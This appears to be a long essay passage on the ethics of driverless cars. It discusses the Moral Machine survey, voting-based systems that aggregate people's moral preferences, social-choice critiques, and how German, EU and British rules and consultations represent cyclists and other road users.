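In each outcome, between one and five characters died. The site drew them from 20 types, including a pregnant woman, a male executive, a homeless person and a cat. Twelve of the 13 dilemmas tested sex, age, fitness, social status, number of characters, and species (humans or pets), with two dilemmas for each. The software also randomly varied whether one of the groups was inside the car, who would die if the car did nothing, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas.

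Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Vice put the number of participants at more than two million. The researchers measured each preference by comparing how often visitors spared characters with and without a given trait, averaging over everything else in the dilemmas. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Visitors spared the young 49 percentage points more often than the elderly, which means they saved the young about three times in four.

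Visitors favoured pedestrians over passengers only slightly, so a car that followed their answers would give people outside it little extra protection. They also favoured athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people. These preferences were weaker, but a developer would struggle to defend building them into a car.

The researchers then grouped 130 countries by their answers. The Western group contained North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern group included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern group consisted of Latin America, France and some places with French ties. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern group than elsewhere, and visitors in the Southern group had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality favored high-status characters more. Those from poorer countries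 with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. The slight preference for pedestrians over passengers was about the same in all three groups.

All the participants were volunteers who had found the site themselves. Awad and colleagues thought they were probably tech-savvy people interested in driverless cars, and warned policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies want. They were somewhat reassured that the groups of countries matched cultural groupings already known from other research. This suggests that the answers weren't random, but it doesn't show how people who didn't take part would have answered. Someone without internet access had no chance to take part, and a seven-year-old who walks to school had very little, even though a car could hit either of them. Only 492,921 participants filled in the optional survey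 about their age, sex, income and beliefs, so the researchers knew little about the rest beyond their location.

The site also limited what visitors could express. A visitor who thought that cars should ignore social status still had to kill either the executive or the homeless man. She could apply some other rule, such as never swerving, but she couldn't object to the question. The outcomes were also certain, which Awad and colleagues admitted was technologically unrealistic. The 40 million answers are about who should die, so they don't show how much room people think a car should leave a bicycle on the narrow street, where nobody is certain to die.

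People's answers also depend on the role they imagine themselves in. In *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, Zackova and Romportl (2018) surveyed 430 Czechs with a median age of 25, about half of whom had degrees. They asked some respondents to imagine sitting in a self-driving car that was about to crash, and others to imagine voting in a national poll on whether such cars should kill their passengers or pedestrians. Zackova and Romportl found the voters' answers less biased than the passengers', and recommended that public consultations ask people as voters. This seems sensible, given the gap that Bonnefon and colleagues found between the cars people approve of and the cars they would buy, although neither group in the Czech survey was asked to imagine being a pedestrian.

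### From paired choices to a decision

Awad and colleagues wanted to know how people judge such dilemmas. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used the same website's data to build software that could decide them (*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, 2017). They had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 visitors, or about 14 each.

The software describes each outcome by 23 features, such as whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many of them belong to each of the 20 character types. It then finds a set of weights for every visitor that best explains his or her choices. The model behind this is

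$$P(\text{voter } i \text{ prefers } x \text{ to } z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

where x and z are the features of two outcomes and β_i is the voter's list of weights. The software multiplies each difference between the outcomes by the voter's weight for it and adds up the results. The function Φ converts this total into a probability. A total of 0 means that the voter is equally likely to choose either outcome, 1 means an 84 per cent chance of choosing x, and 2 means about 98 per cent.

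A car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models, so the software combines them in advance by averaging the weights:

$$\bar{\beta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i$$

When a new dilemma arises, the car scores each available outcome with the averaged weights and chooses the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues intended this only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle it.

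The researchers tested the averaging on 3,000 dilemmas. The averaged model chose the same outcome as a simulated vote among the individual models in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent of cases with ten. But this only compared models with other models. Nobody knows how the 1.3 million visitors would have voted on those dilemmas, so the researchers couldn't check whether the individual models were right.

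Their experiments with simulated voters give some reason for doubt. When each voter gave 30 answers, the learned models picked the right winner 84 per cent of the time with ten features and 75 per cent with 20. Real visitors gave about 14 answers on 23 features, and Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged that this might be too few answers for truly accurate models of individual voters. They cited later work that made better predictions by treating visitors as similar to one another, so that each person's model could draw on everyone's answers.

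Averaging also has a less obvious effect on who wins. Suppose two passengers and a cyclist vote on whether the taxi should pass close or wait (the figures are invented). For each passenger, passing close scores 1.4 points higher than waiting, so he would choose it about 92 per cent of the time. For the cyclist, waiting scores 3.2 points higher, so she would practically always choose it. The average is

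$$\frac{3.2 - 1.4 - 1.4}{3} \approx 0.13$$

in favour of waiting. The taxi waits, although two of the three voters would rather it passed.

The cyclist wins because her answers are more predictable. The model has no information about how much she has at stake. A passenger who chose passing close every time would shift the average just as strongly the other way. Noothigattu and colleagues made a related point about a project that learned weights for kidney patients from people's choices. They observed that if people choose a young patient over an old one 90 per cent of the time, it doesn't follow that treating the young patient is worth nine times as much to society.

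### Virtual democracy and the food charity

A system of this kind has to learn what voters want, and it will sometimes be wrong. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied which voting rules are robust to such errors. They use "virtual democracy" to mean letting models of people vote on decisions those people have no time to consider.

They assumed that each model's errors follow a standard pattern called the Mallows model:

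$$P(\sigma) \propto \varphi^{\,d(\sigma,\,\sigma^*)}$$

Here σ* is the voter's true ranking of the options, σ is the predicted ranking, and d is the number of pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order. The number φ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for less accurate models. If φ is 0.5, a ranking with one pair reversed is half as likely as the correct ranking, and one with two pairs reversed is a quarter as likely. Such a model often reverses options that the voter ranks next to each other, but rarely options she ranks far apart.

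These errors can produce the wrong winner under rules that compare options two at a time and depend only on which has the majority. In an invented example, 60 of 100 voters rank food pantry A just above pantry B, and the other 40 rank B nine places above A. With φ at 0.5, the models get a third of the close comparisons wrong and hardly any of the distant ones. They wrongly predict that about 20 of A's voters prefer B, so B wins the predicted contest by about 60 to 40, although A won the real one by 60 to 40.

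A Borda count is less sensitive to this because it uses each option's position in a voter's ranking, giving the option one point for every other option ranked below it. In the same example, B is 300 points ahead of A in the true rankings (40 × 9 − 60 × 1), and reversing some of the close comparisons only increases its lead. Kahng and colleagues proved that if two options' average scores are far enough apart, the chance that errors reverse their order in a Borda count shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also proved that this guarantee doesn't hold for a large family of rules based on pairwise majorities. These proofs show that a Borda count is likely to give the same result as it would without the errors, but they don't settle whether B should win when 60 of the 100 voters prefer A.

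The theory came out of a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on donated food. Its staff constantly decide which of several hundred organisations should get a donation. One pantry may be close to the donor, for example, while another has gone longer without a delivery. *WeBuildAI* describes how Min Kyung Lee and colleagues let the people involved build an algorithm for these decisions.

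The voters were a few dozen donors, volunteer drivers, employees and representatives of the organisations that receive the food. Each of them compared roughly 100 pairs of possible recipients, described by the type of donation and seven features such as distance and the date of the last delivery. The software learned a model of each person, and these models predicted about 90 per cent of paired choices correctly. When a donation came in, each model ranked the recipients, and a voting rule combined the rankings. There were few voters and no emergency, so the software could run every model separately instead of averaging them first.

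*WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident the models represented their beliefs. It also reports that the process made the algorithm fairer, both in how people arrived at it and in how it distributed food, and exposed inconsistencies in the charity's own decisions. The designers were evaluating their own project, with a small group of committed people. Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project, described the participants as exceptionally thoughtful.

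The project is nevertheless better evidence for voting on robots' behaviour than the Moral Machine is. The voters knew the work, answered many more questions each and had a stake in the result. A city could try something similar by asking cyclists, drivers and passengers to compare ways for a self-driving taxi to overtake a cyclist, with different gaps, speeds and delays. The vote would set a standing policy, so the city could count the votes before any taxi met a cyclist. But even in Pittsburgh, the people who ate the food seem to have been represented only by the organisations that served them.

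### One street, three winners

The voting rule matters even if every model is perfect. Suppose a city asks 100 residents to rank the taxi's three options on the narrow street.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **45 passengers** | Pass close | Wait | Pass wide |
| **25 cyclists** | Pass wide | Wait | Pass close |
| **30 other drivers** | Wait | Pass close | Pass wide |

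The city could count only first choices. It could use a Borda count, which for three options gives 2 points for a first choice, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. Or it could count first choices but give cyclists two votes each, because they are in the most danger.

| Method | Pass close | Wait | Pass wide | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First choices** | 45 | 30 | 25 | Pass close |
| **Borda count** | 120 | 130 | 50 | Wait |
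| **First choices, cyclists doubled** | 45 | 30 | 50 | Pass wide |

The taxi would drive differently under each of the three methods, even though the residents' preferences stay the same. Waiting has the best claim to be what these residents want, because it would beat passing close by 55 votes to 45 and passing wide by 75 to 25, but it wins under only one method. If the cyclists' votes are doubled, passing wide wins, although three-quarters of the residents rank it last. If the city combined the double votes with a Borda count instead, waiting would win again, with 155 points to 120 for passing close and 100 for passing wide.

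The result also depends on who may vote. One could argue that passengers should have no vote, since they chose to get into the taxi and the others didn't choose to meet it. If only the cyclists and other drivers vote, waiting wins by 30 first choices to 25.

Residents may also vote dishonestly. If 11 of the passengers falsely rank waiting last, its Borda score drops from 130 to 119, and passing close wins with 120. To do this, they only need to know how the city counts the votes and roughly how other people will vote.

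### The moral choices inside a count

Seth Baum criticised the appeal to public opinion in a 2020 article, *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that people who design a machine to follow society's views still have to decide who has standing (whose views count), how to measure those views and how to combine them. These are moral decisions, and the designers can't leave them to a vote because they have to make them before anyone votes.

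The taxi example shows all three. The city settles standing when it decides whether passengers may vote and whether cyclists get two votes. It settles measurement when it decides whether to ask for a full ranking or just a favourite. Even with full rankings from everyone, it still has to decide whether second places should earn points.

Kevin Baum (a different Baum) and Slavkovik (2025) developed the argument further in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They distinguish moral aggregation, in which a machine combines considerations such as safety, fairness and delay, from social aggregation, in which it combines different people's judgements. Designers often turn to social aggregation because they can't agree on how to combine the moral considerations. They argue that this only moves the moral commitments to where they are harder to see.

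In Noothigattu and colleagues' system, a single averaged model represents everybody. They proved that all the common voting rules then pick the same winner. But averaging is itself a way of combining votes, so they had already made the controversial choice of how to combine them. In the example with two passengers and a cyclist, taking the middle score instead of the average would make the taxi pass close to the cyclist.

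Designers also cannot look for a rule that everyone would have to accept. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can satisfy a few reasonable conditions in every case. The result should rank one option above another if everybody does, no single voter should be able to dictate it, and the order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count fails the last condition, which is why the 11 passengers could defeat waiting by moving it below an option they had no interest in.

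Anonymity, the condition that a voting rule must ignore who cast which vote, can be controversial even though it sounds obviously fair. Hardly anyone would object to it in an election for mayor, but Baum and Slavkovik point out that identity can matter morally, because people's experience shapes what they understand. A cyclist, for example, knows what it feels like when a car passes too close. Giving her two votes would violate anonymity, but giving her vote the same weight as that of someone who faces no danger is also a moral position.

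The critique is right, but it doesn't make voting pointless, and Baum and Slavkovik don't claim that it does. They want designers to state their assumptions and leave them open to challenge. A company that chooses the gap itself also makes moral commitments, usually without publishing them. If a city announces that it will use a Borda count with one vote for each adult resident, people can at least see which assumptions to challenge.

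In a more optimistic argument for voting, which Noothigattu and colleagues quote, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a system that combines many people's moral views might be better than any one person, because individual mistakes would cancel out. This is plausible for mistakes that people make independently, such as clicking on the wrong picture, but mistakes that most people share don't cancel out. If the preference for executives over homeless people is a prejudice, asking another million people who share it would only measure it more precisely.

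### Outvoted every day

A minority can lose under any voting rule, but a standing policy makes the loss permanent. In ordinary politics, people who lose one vote may win the next because the issue changes, whereas the taxi applies the same result to every pass. If first choices decide, the 25 cyclists lose every time a taxi comes up behind one of them, even though they are a quarter of the voters and might expect to get their way on a quarter of the passes. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) raises this worry in its title.

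The city could share the wins by lottery. Before each pass, the taxi would draw one resident's ballot and follow that person's first choice, so cyclists would get their way in a quarter of cases. But nobody on the street could predict what the next taxi would do, which is dangerous in itself.

A better idea is to let groups block options in proportion to their size. With three options on the ballot, a group with more than a third of the votes could rule out its least favourite on its own. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compares voting rules by how well their winners satisfy this principle. Of the standard rules, the Borda count did best and counting first choices did worst, both in simulated votes on written statements and in sets of real rankings. This is a reason not to settle the taxi's policy by first choices alone, though none of the tests concerned people's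 physical safety.

Proportional blocking would still not help the cyclists in this example, because they have 25 votes and would need 34 to rule out the close pass. A blind pedestrian, who may be the only one in her neighbourhood, would have no chance. Groups that are small and in serious danger need protection that doesn't depend on their numbers.

### What a vote may decide

The philosopher John Harris made a more basic objection to the Moral Machine in 2020. He denied that public agreement gives anyone the right to program cars to endanger innocent people. A pedestrian has a claim not to be killed, and she doesn't lose it because of how two million strangers answered an online survey.

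Awad and colleagues claimed less than this objection implies. They wrote that policymakers needn't follow public opinion and that it shouldn't necessarily be the main arbiter of ethical policy. They wanted policymakers to know what people think, partly because the public might reject cars whose behaviour it found offensive. Harris's objection applies more strongly to a system like Noothigattu and colleagues', in which the vote decides who dies.

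One reply is that any policy for the taxi will put somebody at risk, so refusing to hold a vote leaves the company to decide whom to endanger and doesn't protect the innocent. This is a fair answer in the case of the narrow street, where each of the three options carries some risk. But it shows only that somebody has to choose among the options, not that every option should be on the ballot.

Rights can limit what is put to a vote. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled out distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues noted that this clashes with the strong public preference for saving the young, and expected an outcry when a car sacrificed a child. Such a rule is needed precisely when it is unpopular, because a right that every majority could override would protect nobody. Noothigattu and colleagues also allowed for such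 limits, hoping that designers would gradually add legal and ethical principles to their system and that the vote would decide only what those principles left open.

Baum and Slavkovik's account of moral decisions has a similar structure. The machine first works out which options are permissible and then selects one, and people can vote at the second stage. They also discuss a condition from the economist Amartya Sen, which leaves some matters to individuals whatever the majority wants. Sen showed that no rule can always satisfy both this condition and other reasonable ones. The condition suits a phone that blocks pictures its owner finds offensive better than it suits the taxi, because a single pass affects the physical safety of the cyclist, the passenger and the van driver, so none of them can settle it as a private matter.

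A limit on the danger to any one person, like the one in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, would work better here. With the taxi's invented injury figures, a limit of 6 per million would rule out the close pass, because it exposes the cyclist to a risk of 8 per million. The passengers and the other drivers would then choose waiting over passing wide, by 75 votes to 25. Waiting would also win under a Borda count, and would still win if the cyclists had two votes each.

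The limit therefore protects the cyclists however many there are, and it removes most of the dispute about how to count. But it also determines much of the outcome. With a limit of 9, all three options would stay on the ballot and the close pass could win again, while a limit of 4 would leave only waiting, so the residents would have nothing to vote on.

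## Speaking for road users when the rules are written

A limit on the danger to any one person can settle more than the vote that follows it, as it did for the 100 residents, so it matters a lot who helps write the limit. Few cyclists will ever attend the meeting where it is written, because they have other things to do and drafts of vehicle regulations are long and technical. Someone has to speak for cyclists if they are to have any influence there.

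### What makes someone a representative

Suppose a city is drafting a rule on how driverless taxis overtake bicycles, and three people offer to speak for cyclists. One is a professor who has studied close passes for 20 years, one is a delegate elected by the local cycling club, and one is an engineer at the taxi company who cycles to work every day. All three may have sensible views, but only the delegate can claim that cyclists chose him to speak for them.

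Three tests help distinguish a representative from a well-informed bystander. Authorisation means the people she represents chose her or accepted a procedure for choosing her. Answerability means she has to explain to them what she did, and they can replace her if they don't like it. Knowledge means she understands how the policy affects them, including those whose lives are unlike hers.

The professor has only knowledge, which makes her an adviser. The engineer knows what a close pass feels like, but he can be dismissed only by his employer, not by other cyclists. The delegate's club authorised him and can hold him to account, but its members are fit adults on fast bicycles, so he may know little about how a nervous beginner rides.

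Some road users can't authorise anyone to speak for them. Other people have to appoint a representative for a seven-year-old who walks to school, and check the representative's work. The child is unlikely to notice mistakes, so the representative's knowledge of how children behave near traffic matters more than similar knowledge would in someone representing adults.

### The German commission

Governments have mostly turned to experts. In 2016 Germany's transport minister set up an Ethics Commission on automated driving, which reported the following year. Its chair was Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, and its members included lawyers and philosophers. Eric Hilgendorf led its working group on unavoidable harm.

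The commission ruled out distinctions by age and other personal features. It also said that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't. This rule resembles Kauppinen's principle about responsibility for danger. Both clearly protect someone sunbathing in a park, but it is less clear whether they protect the cyclist, who is moving through traffic herself yet creates much less danger than the taxi.

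The commission also refused to "offset" victims against one another, meaning that a car may not sacrifice one person to save several. It cited the Constitutional Court, which had held in its judgment on hijacked aircraft that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere instruments. But the members saw that programming a car is different, because nobody knows yet who the victims will be. If a program lowers everyone's risk equally, everyone has an interest in it beforehand, including the person it later kills. The commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but would not conclude from this that lives could be offset. It then allowed that a car might minimise casualties when several people are already in immediate danger, though it admitted that its experts disagreed.

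These positions are hard to reconcile, and the members could not agree on one explanation for them. The ban on offsetting is also difficult to apply to the narrow street. The taxi's planner compares small risks rather than certain deaths, and any planner that adds up risks lets a lower risk to one person compensate for a higher risk to another. If the ban covered risks as well as deaths, the taxi could hardly choose between passing close and passing wide.

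The commission had legal and philosophical expertise, but road users had not authorised it and could not replace its members. Its lawyers and philosophers also spent months on whether the number of people harmed should matter and still disagreed, much as the public might have. That is a reason to doubt that expertise could have settled the question.

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 adopted some of the commission's rules. It requires self-driving systems to avoid and reduce harm, put human life above other interests and give no weight to personal characteristics when harm to human life is unavoidable. Parliament left out the commission's ban on offsetting and its rule against sacrificing people who are not involved. It also didn't tell manufacturers whether to protect a larger group at the expense of a smaller one.

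A decree of June 2022 added part of the missing protection. Under the decree, when a self-driving car can save its occupants only by endangering other people's lives, it may not rank those people's protection below that of the occupants. People call this the Mercedes rule because a Mercedes representative had announced that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

The commission influenced the law, but ministers and legislators decided which of its rules to keep. That is arguably how it should be, since voters can remove those politicians but could not remove Di Fabio. The lack of a rule on group size is less satisfactory, because whoever writes the software still has to choose, which leaves the decision to manufacturers, who are also unelected.

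### From expert advice to European rules

The European Commission also appointed a group of experts, who reported in September 2020. They doubted that anyone could regulate exactly what a car does in a critical situation. Their alternative, quoted by Romanova (2024) in *Elements of Legislation for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, is to consider a car's behaviour ethical if it comes from a continuous distribution of risk that aims at safer roads and at equality between categories of road users. The experts also wanted cars to adapt to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, so that those people don't have to adapt to new dangers.

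This suits the narrow street better than the German rules do, because it covers the small risks of ordinary driving. But equality between categories of road users is one aim among several, and the experts did not say how much weight it should have against the total number of injuries. They declined to solve every dilemma themselves and stressed the need to involve the public. Given the three tests, they were right to do so, because they could explain what a distribution of risk is but had no authority from cyclists or van drivers to accept one for them.

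In August 2022 the European Commission adopted technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles. In critical situations, a vehicle must brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and minimise the risk to people inside and outside it. If a risk to life is unavoidable, the vehicle may not weigh people by personal characteristics. It may not put its occupants' safety above that of people outside, and it should take account of how vulnerable the people involved are.

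These provisions don't deal with ordinary overtaking, but if they did, it would be illegal for the taxi's software to give the passenger's risk more weight than the cyclist's. Equal weights would be legal, and with the invented injury figures they would make the taxi pass close. Taking account of vulnerability might mean giving the cyclist extra weight, and even a little extra would make the taxi pass wide. A manufacturer could reply that its injury estimates already account for her vulnerability, since they are higher for someone on a bicycle. Both readings seem possible, and the rules contain no figure to decide between them.

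The European Commission adopts rules of this kind after a committee of national officials has voted on the draft. The officials answer to governments, which answer to voters, so a cyclist in Lyon has some representation. But it is so indirect that she would have great difficulty using it to change a sentence about overtaking.

### Britain's duty to consult

British law gives road users a more definite role. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Transport Secretary must write a statement of principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the minister to consult organisations first, including ones that appear to the minister to represent businesses that make or operate self-driving vehicles, ones that represent road users and ones that represent the cause of road safety. The statement takes effect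 only if both Houses of Parliament approve it.

But the minister chooses the organisations, and "road users" covers motorists as well as cyclists, so a drivers' association could presumably be chosen to represent them. The duty doesn't mention pedestrians, children or disabled people separately.

The government consulted more widely than it had to. In the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the minister Lilian Greenwood encouraged "anyone who feels they will be affected to respond". This is close to the all-affected principle, except that people had to come forward themselves. The call ran from 10 June to 1 September 2025 and contained 39 questions. The Department received 80 responses, according to its summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026).

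| Who responded | Responses |
|---|---|
| **Individuals** | 15 |
| **Safety and road user groups** | 11 |
| **Research, consultancy and professional organisations** | 10 |
| **Insurers** | 9 |
| **Vehicle and technology developers** | 7 |
| **Trade bodies** | 7 |
| **Legal organisations** | 5 |
| **Vehicle operators** | 4 |
| **Local government** | 4 |
| **Emergency services, other public bodies and others** | 8 |
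| **Disability groups** | 0 |
| **Local representative groups** | 0 |

No organisation in the table replied as a disability group, so other people raised disabled people's concerns for them. Many respondents worried that a car might fail to recognise a wheelchair user, someone with a guide dog or a person who moves in an unusual way. One argued that disabled people need representation from the start when companies design services. These respondents may have spoken for disabled people well, but disabled people had not asked them to and had no way to correct them.

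Even road safety organisations form their views in different ways. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) consulted its National Road Safety Committee and a working group on automated vehicles before writing its response. This gives the response more authority than one employee's opinion would have, and RoSPA knows a lot about accidents. But a cyclist outside those groups had no obvious way to object to what RoSPA wrote in her interest.

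### What changed in the British draft

In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the minister Simon Lightwood announced a second consultation in June 2026, this time on a draft of the statement. It closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation paper, another of the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) documents, sets out ten principles and explains what officials concluded from the earlier responses.

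In 2025, 85 per cent of the 59 respondents who answered the question agreed that the statement should contain a principle of equality and fairness. Some opponents thought the forthcoming United Nations rules already covered fairness, and others thought fairness had nothing to do with road safety. The draft contains two principles on the subject. The first is that self-driving vehicles should improve safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The second is that they should interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision.

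Respondents who wanted a higher safety standard were less successful. The Act lets the minister require self-driving cars to be either as safe as a careful and competent human driver or safer. Some respondents thought the lower option was unambitious for machines that don't get tired or distracted. Industry respondents said that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one, and that it would not match emerging international rules. The department chose the lower option largely for those reasons, and added that extra requirements would delay the cars' safety benefits.

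The international rules are a draft UN regulation on automated driving. Governments negotiate such regulations through the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, and the department expected this one to come into force in early 2027 if they adopted it. The draft requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful, competent human driver. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, monitor their vehicles in use and present a structured argument that the automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk. The draft relies on a general standard to deal with unavoidable harm, which leaves room for dispute because careful drivers don't all make the same choice between a cyclist and a van.

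Several respondents wanted Britain to add nothing to the UN requirements. A company that has to satisfy only one set of rules can spread safety technology faster and more cheaply. But relying on the UN rules alone also makes it harder for road users to influence the decision. A cycling group in Leeds can answer a British consultation by email, but to influence a UN regulation it has to persuade the British government, which then has to persuade other governments.

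The principle that vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code is the least philosophical of the ten, but it may be the most useful for the taxi. The Code already advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph. If the street is too narrow for that, the taxi should wait.

The principle about disproportionate risk is harder to apply, because an increase has to be measured against something. Suppose that careful human drivers on this street expose cyclists to 9 serious injuries per million passes and van drivers to 3 (these figures are invented, like those for the taxi). A taxi that passes close exposes the cyclist to 8, so it doesn't increase her risk. A taxi that passes wide reduces her risk to 2 but raises the van driver's to 5, which could count as a disproportionate increase. If the comparison is with human drivers, a principle meant to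 protect vulnerable people could preserve the danger they face now. The principle about people most at risk favours the wide pass, so somebody will have to decide which principle prevails.

The table compares how these texts treat hard choices.

| | Personal characteristics | A smaller group against a larger one | People outside the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| **German commission (2017)** | No distinctions | No offsetting of victims, with disputed exceptions | People who create the risk must not sacrifice those not involved |
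| **German Act (2021) and decree (2022)** | No weighting | No specific rule | May not rank below occupants |
| **EU approval rules (2022)** | No weighting | No specific rule beyond minimising risk | May not rank below occupants, and their vulnerability counts |
| **Draft British principles (2026)** | Extra consideration for children, older adults and disabled people | No specific rule beyond minimising harm | No disproportionate increase in risk to any group |

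The British draft can be reconciled with the others on personal characteristics, though they may seem to conflict. A car can be programmed to slow down near a school because children are unpredictable, without being programmed to value a child's life above an adult's when a crash is unavoidable.

Parliament will make the final decision on the statement. Members of Parliament do well on authorisation and answerability, at least for adult citizens, and unlike the organisations consulted, they can vote on the statement. Their knowledge of close passes will depend on what others tell them. They also represent people on every issue at once, and hardly anyone will choose a candidate because of a sentence about disproportionate risk.

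### Asking people who wouldn't have written in

Consultations reach people who already follow the subject. To hear from others, the Department for Transport commissioned six workshops for its *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). Drivers and non-drivers attended separate workshops in each of three areas: the city of Leicester, the Scottish city of Stirling and the countryside around Acle in Norfolk. Participants watched a video, questioned experts and worked through scenarios on cards before discussing what "careful and competent" driving meant.

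Participants thought that government should set the safety standard and were reluctant to let developers set their own or assess their own performance. They distrusted information that came directly from manufacturers and put most trust in independent certification and real-world results. They moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the standard of an average driver.

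Separating drivers from non-drivers proved worthwhile because it revealed a disagreement that a mixed panel made up mostly of drivers might easily have missed. Many drivers thought most people on the road were already careful and competent, while many non-drivers disagreed because they felt unsafe there. This matters because a standard based on human driving depends on whose opinion of human drivers officials accept.

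The workshops also showed the limits of a few hours' discussion. Participants knew little about collision rates, and they often assumed that a careful driver would have avoided every accident shown on the cards. The researchers recommended testing the wording on a nationally representative sample. A panel like this can inform officials, but it does not represent the public. Participants could speak for themselves, but nobody had sent them to speak for others, and they had nobody to report back to afterwards.

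In dialogues in 15 cities across North America, Europe and Asia, 945 citizens discussed driverless mobility. Participants in every city were optimistic about it, but their trust fell as the level of automation rose, and they preferred to see it used for public transport. Cass, Brown and colleagues at the University of Leeds held eight workshops in 2024 on private and shared vehicles, because sharing offers the largest cuts in carbon emissions.

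The preference for public transport shows how much depends on who chooses the questions. Someone may think a driverless bus would be better for her street than any driverless taxi, however well the taxi drives. One respondent to the British call for evidence wanted the fairness principle to reflect goals such as moving people out of cars, but the ten draft principles are about how each vehicle drives. Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy at University College London, made a similar point about a public consultation on self-driving cars. He wrote that the issues were much more than technical and that poor governance could bring more congestion and less liveable cities.

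### Drivers and the people who study them

A small study of American drivers provides the clearest evidence that experts can misjudge the people they discuss. In *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles*, Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues (2021) took five claims from earlier interviews with officials, academics, trade unionists and industry figures, and checked them with people who drove for a living. Between December 2019 and March 2020, they interviewed four truck drivers and five Uber or Lyft drivers, most of whom were students earning extra money. Each interview lasted 30 to 70 minutes.

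The drivers agreed with the experts that automation would change transport greatly and that employers should be open about it. Their answers didn't settle whether retraining would be manageable, or who was responsible for dealing with the change. They rejected the claim that driving jobs are so unsatisfying and unhealthy that losing them would be good. All nine thought driving was good for them on balance, although one Uber driver said doing it full time would be "an unimaginable hell".

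Interviews with nine people who answered a flyer can't refute a claim about a whole profession, so Dubljević and colleagues were too quick to call it "disconfirmed". But the interviews show that at least some drivers value work that experts had described as a burden. An official who relied on the experts would have seen the loss of these jobs as partly a favour to the drivers.

The drivers also worried that policymakers would not listen to them. One truck driver found it "mind boggling" that people who had never been in a truck were making the rules. A ride-hailing driver pointed out that Waymo was testing in Scottsdale, a hot city with a regular street grid and few people on foot. He expected more trouble on Boston's winding streets, where pedestrians were more common and might step out without realising that a car had no driver. A representative can bring this kind of practical knowledge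 to a meeting of engineers.

The drivers mainly stood to lose income, so their claim differs from the cyclist's, which is to physical safety. Dubljević and colleagues recommended similar studies of pedestrians, public transport users and people with limited mobility, whose situation is closer to the cyclist's.

### Influence, tokenism and delay

Critics of public participation often fear that industry will dominate it. The British figures give some support to this. Developers, operators and trade bodies sent 18 of the 80 responses, compared with 11 from safety and road user groups, and the department accepted industry's main arguments against a higher standard. That doesn't prove industry controlled the outcome, because its arguments may have been right, since it is hard to test a vehicle against a standard that nobody has defined. The fairness principles also went into the draft although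 some respondents thought them unnecessary, and Germany's Mercedes rule contradicted what a large manufacturer had announced.

Relying on industry's evidence may be a bigger problem than the number of letters industry sends. To support the case that the technology is safe, the British consultation paper cited Waymo's research on 56.7 million miles without a human driver, including a claim of 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured cyclists. It also cited a study of insurance claims that used data from Waymo. The research was peer reviewed, and the department warned that the results might not apply to other companies or to Britain. But the workshop participants had said they distrusted information from manufacturers, and a cycling group that doubted the figure would have to challenge it without data from a fleet of its own.

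Other critics suspect that officials consult people after making up their minds. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS, 2024) reported that the government's notes on the bill had already promised a principle on equality and fairness, so the 85 per cent of respondents who supported one a year later were approving an existing plan. Some public engagement also has more than one purpose, such as the Department for Transport's *Great self-driving exploration*, which was designed to learn what people thought of self-driving vehicles and to make them more aware of the technology. Officials can do both honestly, but someone whose job includes promoting awareness may not be the best person to record objections.

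The British exercises did achieve something, though. Both the written answers and the workshops described good driving as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and the department based its principles on behaviour instead of a numerical target. Its reasons for rejecting a numerical target and a higher standard are public, so a cyclist who disagrees knows what she has to argue against. This gives her the right to object and get an answer, which earlier seemed the least she needed for lasting protection, but it doesn't give her a share in the decision.

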